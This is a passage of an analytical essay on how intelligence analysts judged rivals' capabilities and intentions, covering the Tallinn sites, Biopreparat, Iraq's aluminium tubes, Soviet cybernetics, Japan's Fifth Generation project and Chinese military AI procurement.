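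Tallinn probably strengthened the case for these weapons but was not essential to it. The Moscow system was a real missile defence, and Pentagon planners were already assuming something far larger. The 1966 *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council Staff* reported that the CIA was almost certain Tallinn was for air defence. It added that McNamara had tested his forces against an imagined Soviet system of 4,500 interceptors, and had also assumed that American decoys would fail and that no bombers would get through. Planners who started from those assumptions had little need to know what the Tallinn sites were. In 1969 *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* argued that the United States needed little more intelligence on Soviet ABMs because it had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a much greater defence than the agencies expected.

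### Biopreparat

Biological research is even harder to interpret from outside than a launch site. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. It was starting a massive expansion of its own programme at the time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which looked to outsiders like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the programme had five military facilities, plus nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

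A large country needs vaccines, medicines and research on crops and livestock, so it would have many such institutes whether or not it wanted weapons. Distinguishability was therefore very low. The best evidence of a military purpose was in the chain of command. A presentation at the University of Maryland (2013) identifies the Military Industrial Commission as the programme's overseer and a small directorate of the General Staff as responsible for its military side. A drug company would not normally report to either. But satellite images could not show whom the institutes reported to, and the convention had no inspection system that might have revealed it.

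Western governments also had reasons not to look closely. The American biological weapons programme had produced usable weapons, but when President Nixon ended it in 1969, the way he announced it left the impression that such weapons were uncontrollable and had never worked well. Governments that thought the weapons nearly worthless and were preoccupied with nuclear missiles could easily assume that Moscow agreed. In 1979 people died in the city of Sverdlovsk after a leak from a military laboratory, and American officials suspected a breach of the convention. Even so, a senior British official that year called the biological threat nebulous.

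Evidence from people changed their minds. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected to Britain. According to Wright's obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), he described a network of secret laboratories with several thousand scientists and technicians, disguised as a commercial organisation. One later account, CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, reports that he said the programme was ten times the size Western experts had supposed. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to open the sites, and their specialists visited several in January 1991. Their hosts insisted that the work was defensive, but the visitors saw facilities that made little sense for civilian medicine. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme. That autumn a second defector, Biopreparat's deputy director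 Ken Alibek, described it more fully.

Soviet officials seem to have misjudged the United States in a way that mirrored the West's mistake about them. They did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up a working weapon, and they considered the convention worthless. By his later account, Alibek believed in a secret American programme until December 1991, when he joined a Soviet inspection of American sites and found no sign of one. American drug companies and defensive laboratories would have looked as ambiguous to Soviet officials as Soviet ones did to American officials.

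This is stronger evidence of the scientists' beliefs than of the leadership's. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the highest decisions were made, and officials who wanted scientists to break a treaty had an obvious motive to tell them that the Americans were breaking it too. Even if the leadership knew the United States had stopped, it might have expanded its programme to get an advantage nobody else had. The size of the programme is compatible with either belief, so fear of a secret American effort remains only a plausible motive.

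### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. It obtained samples when authorities abroad seized a shipment. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for reactors or bombs. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reports that the CIA inferred from the size of the order that Iraq intended to build a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. Nuclear experts at the Energy Department's laboratories disagreed, as did the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations. They thought the tubes were more likely to be the bodies of small artillery rockets.

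Iraq already made such a rocket, 81 millimetres across, and had declared it to inspectors in 1996. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as the ones in that rocket. The Energy Department thought they were too narrow and their walls too thick for centrifuge rotors, and that they would have needed substantial changes. The CIA replied that they resembled older centrifuge designs, which Iraq had built without much foreign help. The Energy Department's specialists thought Iraq would return to the better design it had been working on before the 1991 Gulf War.

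An exact match with a known rocket should have counted as strong evidence that the tubes were for rockets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer of rocket tubes would order those dimensions 90% of the time. A centrifuge buyer would copy them as a disguise 10% of the time and otherwise match them by chance 1% of the time, for a total of about 11%. The match is then roughly eight times as likely if the tubes are for rockets. An analyst who had been 80% sure they were for centrifuges should have lowered that estimate to about 33%.

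The CIA's other arguments were weaker. It thought the price, up to $17.50 a tube, was too high for rockets, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes with looser specifications. It also thought the specifications were too exacting for a rocket. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* reports that engineers outside the CIA disagreed, saying that designers who lacked confidence in their own skills would copy a foreign rocket as precisely as they could. The size of the order also weakened the case for centrifuges. It was enough for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, about ten times what Iraq would have needed to make one bomb a year, and no country had built a secret programme on that scale.

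Some analysts lacked the facts they needed, and others chose not to get them. The Army's specialists on conventional weapons said the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets, but their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, even though the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested tracking down the specifications of the Italian rocket that the Iraqis had copied. The agency rejected the idea in early September 2002, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges. It had contractors spin the tubes to see whether they could survive centrifuge speeds, and the agencies quarrelled over the results. But a successful test would have shown only that the tubes could serve as rotors, which the Energy Department accepted.

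### Why the worse reading was plausible

Iraq's record made the CIA's suspicions reasonable. In November 1990 the agencies thought it unlikely that Iraq would have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a much larger programme than any intelligence service had suspected, and Iraq went on hiding parts of it until 1995. Inspections ended in 1998, and by 2002 analysts were afraid of being surprised again.

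The CIA came to treat evidence for the innocent explanation as a further sign of guilt. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the agency called this a cover story. According to a defence of the CIA quoted by National Review, an Iraqi agent also tried to get the seized tubes released by claiming they were for racing-car parts in Lebanon. He was surely lying. But according to the same defence, UN sanctions prohibited Iraq from acquiring the tubes for any purpose, so a man buying rocket parts would have had to lie too. The lie therefore hardly favoured either explanation.

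The October 2002 estimate stated that most agencies regarded the tubes as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, writing in a passage reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive attempt to get nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which had the government's best-informed sceptics about the tubes, rejected the centrifuge theory but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. It cited other purchases and reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The Niger reports turned out to be based on forged documents.

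After the invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for prohibited weapons, found no attempt to rebuild a nuclear weapons capability after 1991. It concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have been better for centrifuges, and was using them to make rockets. This did not explain why, just before the war, the Iraqis had accepted lower-quality local tubes for their rockets while still trying to buy tubes with strict specifications abroad. American analysts had looked for a technical reason for the specifications. The group concluded that the reason was largely bureaucratic, as frightened engineers had tightened the specifications to satisfy a demanding boss, without working out why their rockets were inaccurate.

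A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, reported on the failure in 2005, and its criticisms fed into later reforms of how analysts work. It blamed the agencies for their error over the tubes, a mainly technical question they could have answered at the time, but not for suspecting Iraq or for failing to discover what only a few of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew. The agencies had started with a reasonable hypothesis, come to presume it was true, and then demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission found no evidence that policymakers had pressed analysts to change their judgments, but it described an environment that "did not encourage skepticism". An Energy Department analyst told the commission that the department had not wanted to deny, on the eve of war, that Iraq was rebuilding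 its programme. Analysts may censor themselves in such a climate without being told to.

### Two false alarms and a missed programme

In both false alarms, analysts gave too much weight to what an object could do. In 1966 Helms could not rule out that Tallinn was a missile defence, and in 2002 the CIA told policymakers that all the agencies agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges. Dual-use goods can nearly always serve the feared purpose, so agreement that they could is weak evidence of what they are for. It was more useful to compare the feared explanation with the innocent one, which fitted the details better in both cases. The CIA made that comparison over Tallinn but neglected it over Iraq, so its general competence cannot explain the difference. In the 1960s its analysts kept looking for features that would distinguish the two explanations, and they corrected their own mistake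 about the missile's wings.

Biopreparat attracted too little scrutiny because its innocent explanation was so ordinary. The Tallinn sites and the tubes stood out because they were new and strange, but anyone would expect to find a vaccine institute in the Soviet Union. A state that wants to hide a weapons programme will prefer a setting like that. The West needed someone who had worked inside Biopreparat, since better satellites would have helped little.

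Insiders can also mislead. The American claim in 2002 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended almost entirely on an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. American analysts believed him partly because he confirmed what they already thought. Pasechnik, by contrast, told British intelligence something it had not expected. A fabricator could do that too, so the stronger reason to believe Pasechnik is that inspectors and a second defector later supported his account.

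Two false alarms and one missed programme do not show which error is more common. Historians can study a false alarm once the sites or goods have been examined, but they learn of a hidden programme only if somebody exposes it. Without Pasechnik, foreign observers might have continued for years to see Biopreparat as a Soviet drug company of little interest.

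## Two earlier computing rivalries: Soviet cybernetics and Japan's Fifth Generation

Analysts could photograph bombers, missiles and launch sites, but on two other occasions Western experts were alarmed mainly by what a rival announced. In the early 1960s, some CIA analysts believed that the Soviet Union would link its computers into a national network, run its whole economy through it and outproduce the West. Twenty years later, American and British computer scientists warned that a Japanese government project in AI could capture the world computer industry. The Soviet Union never built the network, and the Japanese project ended with prototypes that Japan's computer companies had little use for.

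### What cybernetics meant in Moscow

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating up or down. Wiener's followers described bodies, brains and economies in similar terms. The Soviet press attacked the new science, and in 1954 a Soviet dictionary of philosophy still called it a "reactionary pseudoscience". In *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, Peters (2012) finds that these attacks were mostly routine anti-Americanism and had little to do with the content of cybernetics.

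Within ten years of Stalin's death in 1953, cybernetics had become the fashionable language of reform. The historian Slava Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) describes how broadly Soviet scientists used the word. Geneticists, whose subject Stalin's regime had suppressed, called their work "biological cybernetics", and mathematical economists called theirs "economic cybernetics". An institute of cybernetics might therefore be doing almost anything that involved mathematics or computers. The CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) reported that the number of such institutes had roughly doubled in a year. Some of this apparent growth came from new names, since the report also says that two of the six new institutes, in Yerevan and Baku, were reorganised computer centres.

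The economists had the boldest plan. They wanted regional computer centres to collect economic data and a national network to join them, so that planners could steer the economy as a single system. According to Peters, the plan appealed to officials because they saw it as a way to keep central control of the country without Stalin's violence. In October 1961, in time for a Communist Party congress, the Academy of Sciences published a volume called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. In its new programme, the party promised wide use of computers in industry, planning and management.

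### From the CIA to the White House

The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 its head, John Ford, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at Defense Secretary McNamara's house, until news of the Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Two days later he sent a written summary to Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy. Ford wrote that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the Cold War through cybernetics and that the United States had nothing comparable. He wrote as a private citizen, because the CIA had taken no official position. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy. Schlesinger thought that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be managing whole groups of Soviet industries, and that if America kept neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished".

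In November the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' efforts. Wiesner assembled a panel of leading mathematicians, economists and computer scientists, which met several times in 1963. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research American companies already did. The panel reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who took part in the work, later said that if the panel had called the Soviet project dangerous, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years.

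Simon's story reflects well on him, but its conclusion is persuasive because it went against the interests of his field. Wiesner chose people who understood what computers could do, whereas Team B's organisers chose people for their sombre view of Soviet aims. The alarm depended on the technical claim that a network could make a planned economy far more productive, and experts on Soviet ideology could not have tested that claim.

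The CIA continued its warnings in February 1964, when it sent about a hundred officials a secret report on Soviet cybernetics, including the planned network. That July, a separate report on Soviet AI research (CIA, 1964) judged the work about as advanced as America's and likely to progress at least as fast. It argued that the "unusual freedom of open discussion" allowed to the scientists showed how much the regime valued their research. Three years earlier, the Air Force had drawn the same conclusion about Soviet missiles from the secrecy around them. If openness and secrecy can both be taken as signs that a programme is important, neither is much use as an indicator. Gerovitch's history gives another reason for the openness, which is that reform-minded scientists had gone into cybernetics to escape official dogma.

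The AI report relied mainly on published Soviet writing, much of it by people trying to persuade their own government. Gerovitch concludes that CIA analysts confused the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticists with policy. Scientists would have written confidently about a national network whether they had the leadership's full support or were still asking for it, so their articles had a likelihood ratio close to one. The party programme was better evidence because the leadership had approved it, but the leadership could approve a sentence in favour of computers without committing to anything.

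### Why the Soviet Union never built the network

A 1964 CIA report suggested that architects and engineers were already drawing up plans for the network's headquarters on a chosen site in Moscow. The institute responsible for the idea, founded in 1963, then occupied a few rooms and had no computer. It received its first in 1967, a slow and unreliable machine that it had to install in a local school. It did not have its own building until the mid-1970s.

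In the 1966 report, the CIA counted 350 computer centres that "might become nodes" in the network, up from 240 a year earlier. A footnote explained that the increase covered centres "built or identified" during the year, so some of the growth may have come from better American information. The analysts warned that Soviet research on the network was at an early stage. They also recognised that Soviet industry was poor at producing computers, though they expected it to improve. But they could not tell from a count of centres whether anyone meant to connect them. According to Gerovitch, a centre rarely had more than one machine, and its owners did not intend to share it.

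Historians emphasise that computerised planning threatened the power of officials who made decisions and controlled information, and that these officials delayed it with repeated reviews. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), a study by an outside contractor, adds that the statistical administration and the state planning committee each wanted to dominate the planning network. The armed forces were building their own. When economists proposed sharing it, the defence ministry replied that it already got all the money it asked for, and that if the two sides cooperated neither would get any. The ministry therefore had no reason to want a dual-use network, though an outside observer might have expected one because it made technical sense.

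Cost and equipment also mattered. The New East Digital Archive reports that planners expected the network to cost 20 billion roubles and need 300,000 operators. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers, while the United States had 62,500. That October the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered the plan and left it "neither fully rejected nor approved", according to Yee's 2017 review of Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation*. Technology and Society's review of the book reports that Peters blames the failure on institutional barriers and conflicts of interest. The shortage of computers is consistent with his explanation, because a government that had made the network a high priority could have given it more of them.

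Soviet leaders wanted computers in economic management and eventually paid for them. The CIA's 1987 study puts spending on automated management systems at one billion roubles in 1966–70 and six billion in 1976–80. Yet after two decades fewer than 10% of enterprises had such a system, and most of these systems handled only accounts. Factory managers had little reason to install one. Installation disrupted production and could make them miss their targets, and a working system made it harder to manipulate the figures they sent to Moscow. The CIA analysts of the 1960s were therefore partly right about the aim, but they badly overestimated the capability it would produce.

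### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan was an American ally, so the second alarm was mainly about trade. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers at an international conference in Tokyo. The first four generations had used valves, transistors, integrated circuits and chips with very many components. The fifth was meant to reason with stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language, interpret pictures and translate between languages. Work began in 1982 at ICOT, a new institute in Tokyo whose director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, brought in young researchers on loan from the main electronics companies.

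Fuchi's group chose logic programming. An ordinary program lists the steps for a computer to carry out, whereas a logic program states facts and rules from which the computer infers what follows. For example, the computer can infer that Aiko is Yuki's grandmother from the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yuki's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Existing computers could make perhaps tens of thousands of such inferences a second. The project aimed for between 100 million and one billion, using many processors in parallel.

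The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. It argued that Japan was trying to take the lead in computing through AI, and that the United States needed its own national effort. Feigenbaum had an interest in the answer, since he had pioneered expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to problems such as medical diagnosis) and helped found companies that sold them. But the fear was reasonable, because MITI had sponsored joint research on chips in the late 1970s and Japanese companies had since captured most of the market for the newest memory chips.

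Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that MITI wanted commercial leadership. It also wanted to show that Japan could do original research after decades of criticism for copying, and an ambitious, risky project served that aim even if it led to no product. The budget suggested that Japan was staking only a modest amount on success. Western accounts put the plan at about $850 million over ten years, including money from industry, while IBM alone was spending billions of dollars a year on research and development. ICOT also published its results and welcomed foreign visitors, which would have made a decisive commercial lead harder to protect.

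By 1992 ICOT had built parallel machines that could make more than 100 million inferences a second, but it had not produced the computer it originally planned, which would converse and translate. Speed did not solve the problem of writing down enough knowledge and rules for a machine to cope with ordinary life. Meanwhile, cheap general-purpose computers had improved so quickly that few customers needed special hardware for logic. In June 1992 Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times that Japan had spent more than $400 million and was offering the software free to anyone. Supporters could fairly answer that ICOT had achieved respectable results for basic research by advancing parallel programming and training a generation of researchers.

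| | Soviet network | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Announced plan | A national computer network to run the planned economy | Parallel computers that reason and converse |
| Money | Never fully funded, though separate management systems received billions of roubles | More than $400 million, 1982–92 |
| Capability achieved | Unconnected systems, mostly for accounts | Fast prototypes with little commercial use |
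| Intention attributed | Victory over the West through a superior economy | Dominance of the world computer industry |
| Intention in hindsight | Better central planning, with no agreement on who would control it | Commercial leadership and a reputation for original research |

### Whether the responses were wasted

Research funded in response to a mistaken alarm may still be worth the money, because it can be valuable whatever the rival was doing, whereas weapons bought against an imaginary threat may have little other use.

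The cybernetics scare coincided with a boom in American computing. From 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) lavishly funded AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere. It later created ARPANET, which went online in 1969 and was the forerunner of the internet. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters credits ARPANET's success partly to well-managed state subsidies. J. C. R. Licklider, who started ARPA's AI funding, divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's office and had worked closely with two members of the cybernetics panel. Gerovitch thinks the scare drew American science administrators' attention to how people and computers interact.

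The evidence that the scare caused the boom is weak. Licklider had published his vision of linked computer centres in 1960, before the CIA's warnings, and he sold interactive computing to the Pentagon as a solution to problems of military command. The panel had also told the White House that the Soviet threat was imaginary. The scare even made federal money harder to get, because it associated cybernetics with communism. If the scare helped bring about ARPANET, it did far more good than harm, but Licklider would probably have pursued the idea without it.

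The response to Japan is easier to trace. In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, and its leaders used the Japanese challenge to help win support in Congress. The programme was to produce a self-driving army vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA spent an extra $1 billion over ten years, more than twice what Pollack reported for the Japanese project. Britain's Alvey programme, which also began in 1983, planned to spend £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public money, on chips, software engineering, AI and the design of easy-to-use systems.

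Strategic Computing did not produce the machine intelligence it had promised either, but parts of it proved valuable. Its work on the army vehicle and a related project at Carnegie Mellon University laid foundations for later self-driving cars. It also supported the development of a military transport planning tool that American forces used during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. DARPA said the savings from that tool alone had more than repaid its investment in AI over 30 years. However, DARPA was judging its own spending, and that investment covered far more than the response to Japan.

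Crediting the scare with these results also requires showing that the money would otherwise have gone to something less useful. That is plausible for Britain, where a critical government-commissioned report had led to deep cuts in AI research in the 1970s. Alvey revived the field and got universities and companies working together. But it did not save the industry it was meant to protect, and in 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. Fujitsu had lent researchers to ICOT, but its strength came from selling conventional computers.

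## China's military AI, read from budgets, policy and procurement

Nobody can yet compare forecasts of China's military AI with what China built, as historians can with American forecasts of Soviet bombers, missiles and computers. Western analysts rely mostly on public evidence to infer how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, intends to use AI. This evidence consists of government policy, estimates of spending, and the notices in which the PLA asks for bids and announces the winners. Analysts can learn a good deal from the notices about what PLA units want, but much less about whether the units got it.

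### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of moving technology and resources between the civilian economy and the armed forces. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) trace the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms manufacturers to also make civilian goods. President Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007. According to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (Department of Defense, 2025), Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 made himself head of the commission that carries it out. Chinese officials now use the term less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change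 in the government's goals for the defence industry.

For AI, the policy works through conferences, research grants, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. Civilian companies can also get subsidies and tax breaks for adapting their products to military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The Pentagon says these channels give the PLA "an opportunity" to put private breakthroughs into military systems, which does not mean that every breakthrough ends up there. State-owned arms companies are still protected from competition for major weapons. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA the TB-001 combat drone, was one of the first private companies known to have supplied a complete military system.

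Much of China's spending on AI and chips has civilian purposes, though an analyst who knows the policy but not the practice might count it all as military. In May 2024 the Chinese government put $47.5 billion into the third phase of a fund for its semiconductor industry, which makes chips for phones and cars as well as for AI and weapons. Counting that money as military spending would mostly measure China's industrial policy. The $47.5 billion is almost 90 times the total value of the PLA's AI contracts for 2023 and 2024 that McFaul and colleagues could price.

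Leaving out all civilian spending would also be misleading. The PLA has asked contractors to install language models that DeepSeek trained at its own expense and lets anyone download. The PLA has to pay only for the servers and engineers, so its budget understates what it can do. It can also benefit from American spending. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. But civilian spending can't count as military just because an army benefits from it, or part of OpenAI's budget would be Chinese military spending. It is more useful to ask which civilian products the PLA adopts and what it uses them for.

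### What the spending estimates count

In 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET estimated, with low to moderate confidence, that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. They were more confident that the figure was not in the tens of billions. Some American officials and commentators in the late 2010s believed that the government was spending that much each year.

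Later estimates look more closely at the armed forces, but they do not all measure the same thing. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, which estimates that China spent about $6 billion more on military equipment in 2024 than the Pentagon did. That estimate covers all PLA procurement, not only AI.

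| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Arnold, for 2018 | A few billion dollars | Government money for AI research, civilian and military |
| An estimate from 2021 | More than $1.6 billion a year | All PLA spending on AI |
| McFaul and colleagues, for 2023–24 | $535.5 million over two years | Published AI contracts with a stated price |
| Long Term Strategy Group, for 2024 | $158 billion | All PLA procurement, whether or not it involves AI |

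The total for published contracts certainly understates the PLA's spending on AI. McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 notices of AI contracts, but 767 of them gave no price. If those contracts were worth as much on average as the others, the total would rise to about $730 million, or $365 million a year. The annual figure would still be less than a quarter of the 2021 estimate, and about 0.2% of the consultancy's figure for all PLA procurement. The missing prices therefore matter less than the classified contracts, whose value nobody outside the Chinese government knows. The study may also have counted some spending that wasn't on AI, because its definition included virtual reality, data collection and "smart manufacturing". A cautious analyst might put the PLA's annual spending on AI anywhere from a few hundred million dollars to several billion.

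The trend is uncertain too. The PLA published 1,039 notices of AI contracts between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. Their stated value rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. McFaul and colleagues concluded, plausibly, that the PLA had significantly expanded its purchases. But it may also have published a larger share of its contracts, or begun to describe ordinary software as AI, much as Soviet institutes renamed themselves when cybernetics became fashionable.

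### What the PLA asks for and buys

In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report that drew on Chinese procurement records. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA wanted servers that could run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The PLA was using Chinese models in cyber exercises for tasks labelled "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in the records, and had explored using them to write software on isolated internal networks. It was also interested in using AI to write medical records and help doctors make decisions.

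The committees also found that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, most recently in August. The visits are weaker evidence than the servers, because outsiders don't know what the visitors discussed. A military unit might go to an AI company to buy something, to recruit staff or to learn. The committees' Republican chairmen were also campaigning to keep Chinese models out of American federal contracts, which gave them a reason to choose striking examples.

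In a larger study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (February 2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used a language model to help find and translate the requests, then read a large subset. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and found no requests for major weapons systems. Most projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months.

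Many of the requests were for software to help commanders make decisions. One unit wanted to predict how political events would develop, and another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Other requests were for ways to find ships and submarines or to interfere with satellite signals, which the CSET researchers read as an effort to counter American strengths. The PLA also wanted to produce and detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). More mundane requests included a security system with over 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses, and a project to use a language model to monitor the internet for signs of a new epidemic.

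Some of these requests match problems that Chinese military researchers have described in print. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the previous year's Pentagon report on their complaints that the PLA lacked staff with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing material for foreigners. Generative AI could help with that. The PLA also doubts its officers' judgment, and Probasco and colleagues think this may make decision aids especially attractive. When a published complaint and a later purchase request point to the same need, an analyst can be more confident about the purpose than with either one alone.

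The 2025 study by McFaul and colleagues covers the same two years but looks at who won the contracts. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one, the researchers investigated the 338 that won two or more.

| Type of supplier | Number | Total stated value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
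| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and military electronics, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company. Among companies that report no state ownership, iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20, including one for a system to process and translate speech. Civilian universities also won contracts. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian register of Chinese universities with military ties rates as low risk, won five.

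An earlier CSET study of contracts from 2020 found that most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies founded after 2010. The newer figures fit that finding by number of companies, but the state-owned firms received more than twice as much money as the private ones. The distinction between the two groups is also unclear, because McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies disclosed about their owners and assume that many "private" suppliers have informal ties to the state.

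### What a contract reveals

A contract is better evidence of purpose than a budget because it ties the money to a buyer and a task. Almost any government with a modern economy would spend more on AI in the 2020s, whatever its military plans, but far fewer would order algorithms that pick out underwater objects in sonar data. Such an order is therefore strong evidence of a plan to detect submarines.

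The buyer's identity can matter as much as the task. Several requests in the *Wish List* study were for maps and forecasts of ocean temperature and salinity. Fishing fleets and weather services use these, but navies also use them to predict how sound will travel under water. If a fisheries ministry had made the same requests, they would be weak evidence of military interest.

Even a very specific contract shows only how the PLA plans to use the product. A system that finds American submarines would help China both defend its coast and keep the US Navy away during an attack on Taiwan. Buying commercial AI does not suggest unusual ambitions either. DefenseScoop reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform that offers commercial AI to millions of its staff, starting with Google's models.

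Probasco and colleagues also could not tell from requests for bids whether the projects produced anything that worked or that the PLA adopted. Follow-up orders from several units for the same product would be better evidence of adoption than another round of small trials. The Pentagon report describes the PLA as still working out the theory and operational concepts for "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would be used throughout the force. It also found that the AI features associated with some new Chinese drones and aircraft were either aspirations or modest functions for narrow tasks. In 1955, American analysts made the mistake of estimating Soviet bomber production from a display over Moscow.

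The small sums in these requests are not good grounds for reassurance. The PLA publishes the requests largely to reach companies that have not worked with it before, so the collection over-represents small and less secret projects. If China were running a crash programme in military AI, its biggest contracts would probably be classified, and the public ones might look much as they do now. The short deadlines do not justify alarm either, because they would suit a government trying out many cheap ideas and expecting most to fail, as well as one in a great hurry.

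Deliberate deception is a smaller worry. Beijing could plant false requests, but 3,789 organisations bid for the contracts in the 2025 study, and bidders would notice if the projects did not exist. Beijing could more easily withhold whatever it did not want foreigners to see. Outsiders also have trouble checking the CSET researchers' interpretation, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers did not cite individual documents, given the sensitivity of the material. The researchers were also unsure whether some of the cyber projects they included involved AI.

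### Two official assessments

The latest Pentagon report, from December 2025, and the U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) annual threat assessment, from March, both mix statements about capability and intention. The table separates their main judgments into these two kinds.

| | Capability | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, December 2025 | Chinese language models have narrowed the gap with the best American ones, though limited access to advanced chips held the industry back in 2024. The PLA is experimenting with AI for drones, intelligence, decisions, cyber operations and propaganda. | China wants to displace the United States as the most powerful nation, and to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. |
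| Intelligence agencies, March 2026 | China is the most capable competitor in AI. The PLA is probably making "steady but uneven progress" on the forces it would use against Taiwan. | China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and would prefer to gain it without force. |

The two documents can both be correct about Taiwan. The Pentagon's date is a deadline for the PLA to be ready, while the intelligence agencies' judgment is about whether China's leaders plan to use that readiness. A reader who confuses the two may mistake a readiness target for a plan to go to war. The American agencies of the late 1940s kept such questions in separate papers.

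Both documents are firmer about what China could do with AI than about what it intends. The Pentagon lists military tasks for which language models "are useful", such as writing code for cyber operations, but they would be just as useful to any army. The intelligence agencies' section on AI has no separate judgment about the PLA's use of it. China announced in a 2017 government plan that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the agencies did not have to infer that aim from data centres or contracts. That aim covers the economy as well as the armed forces.

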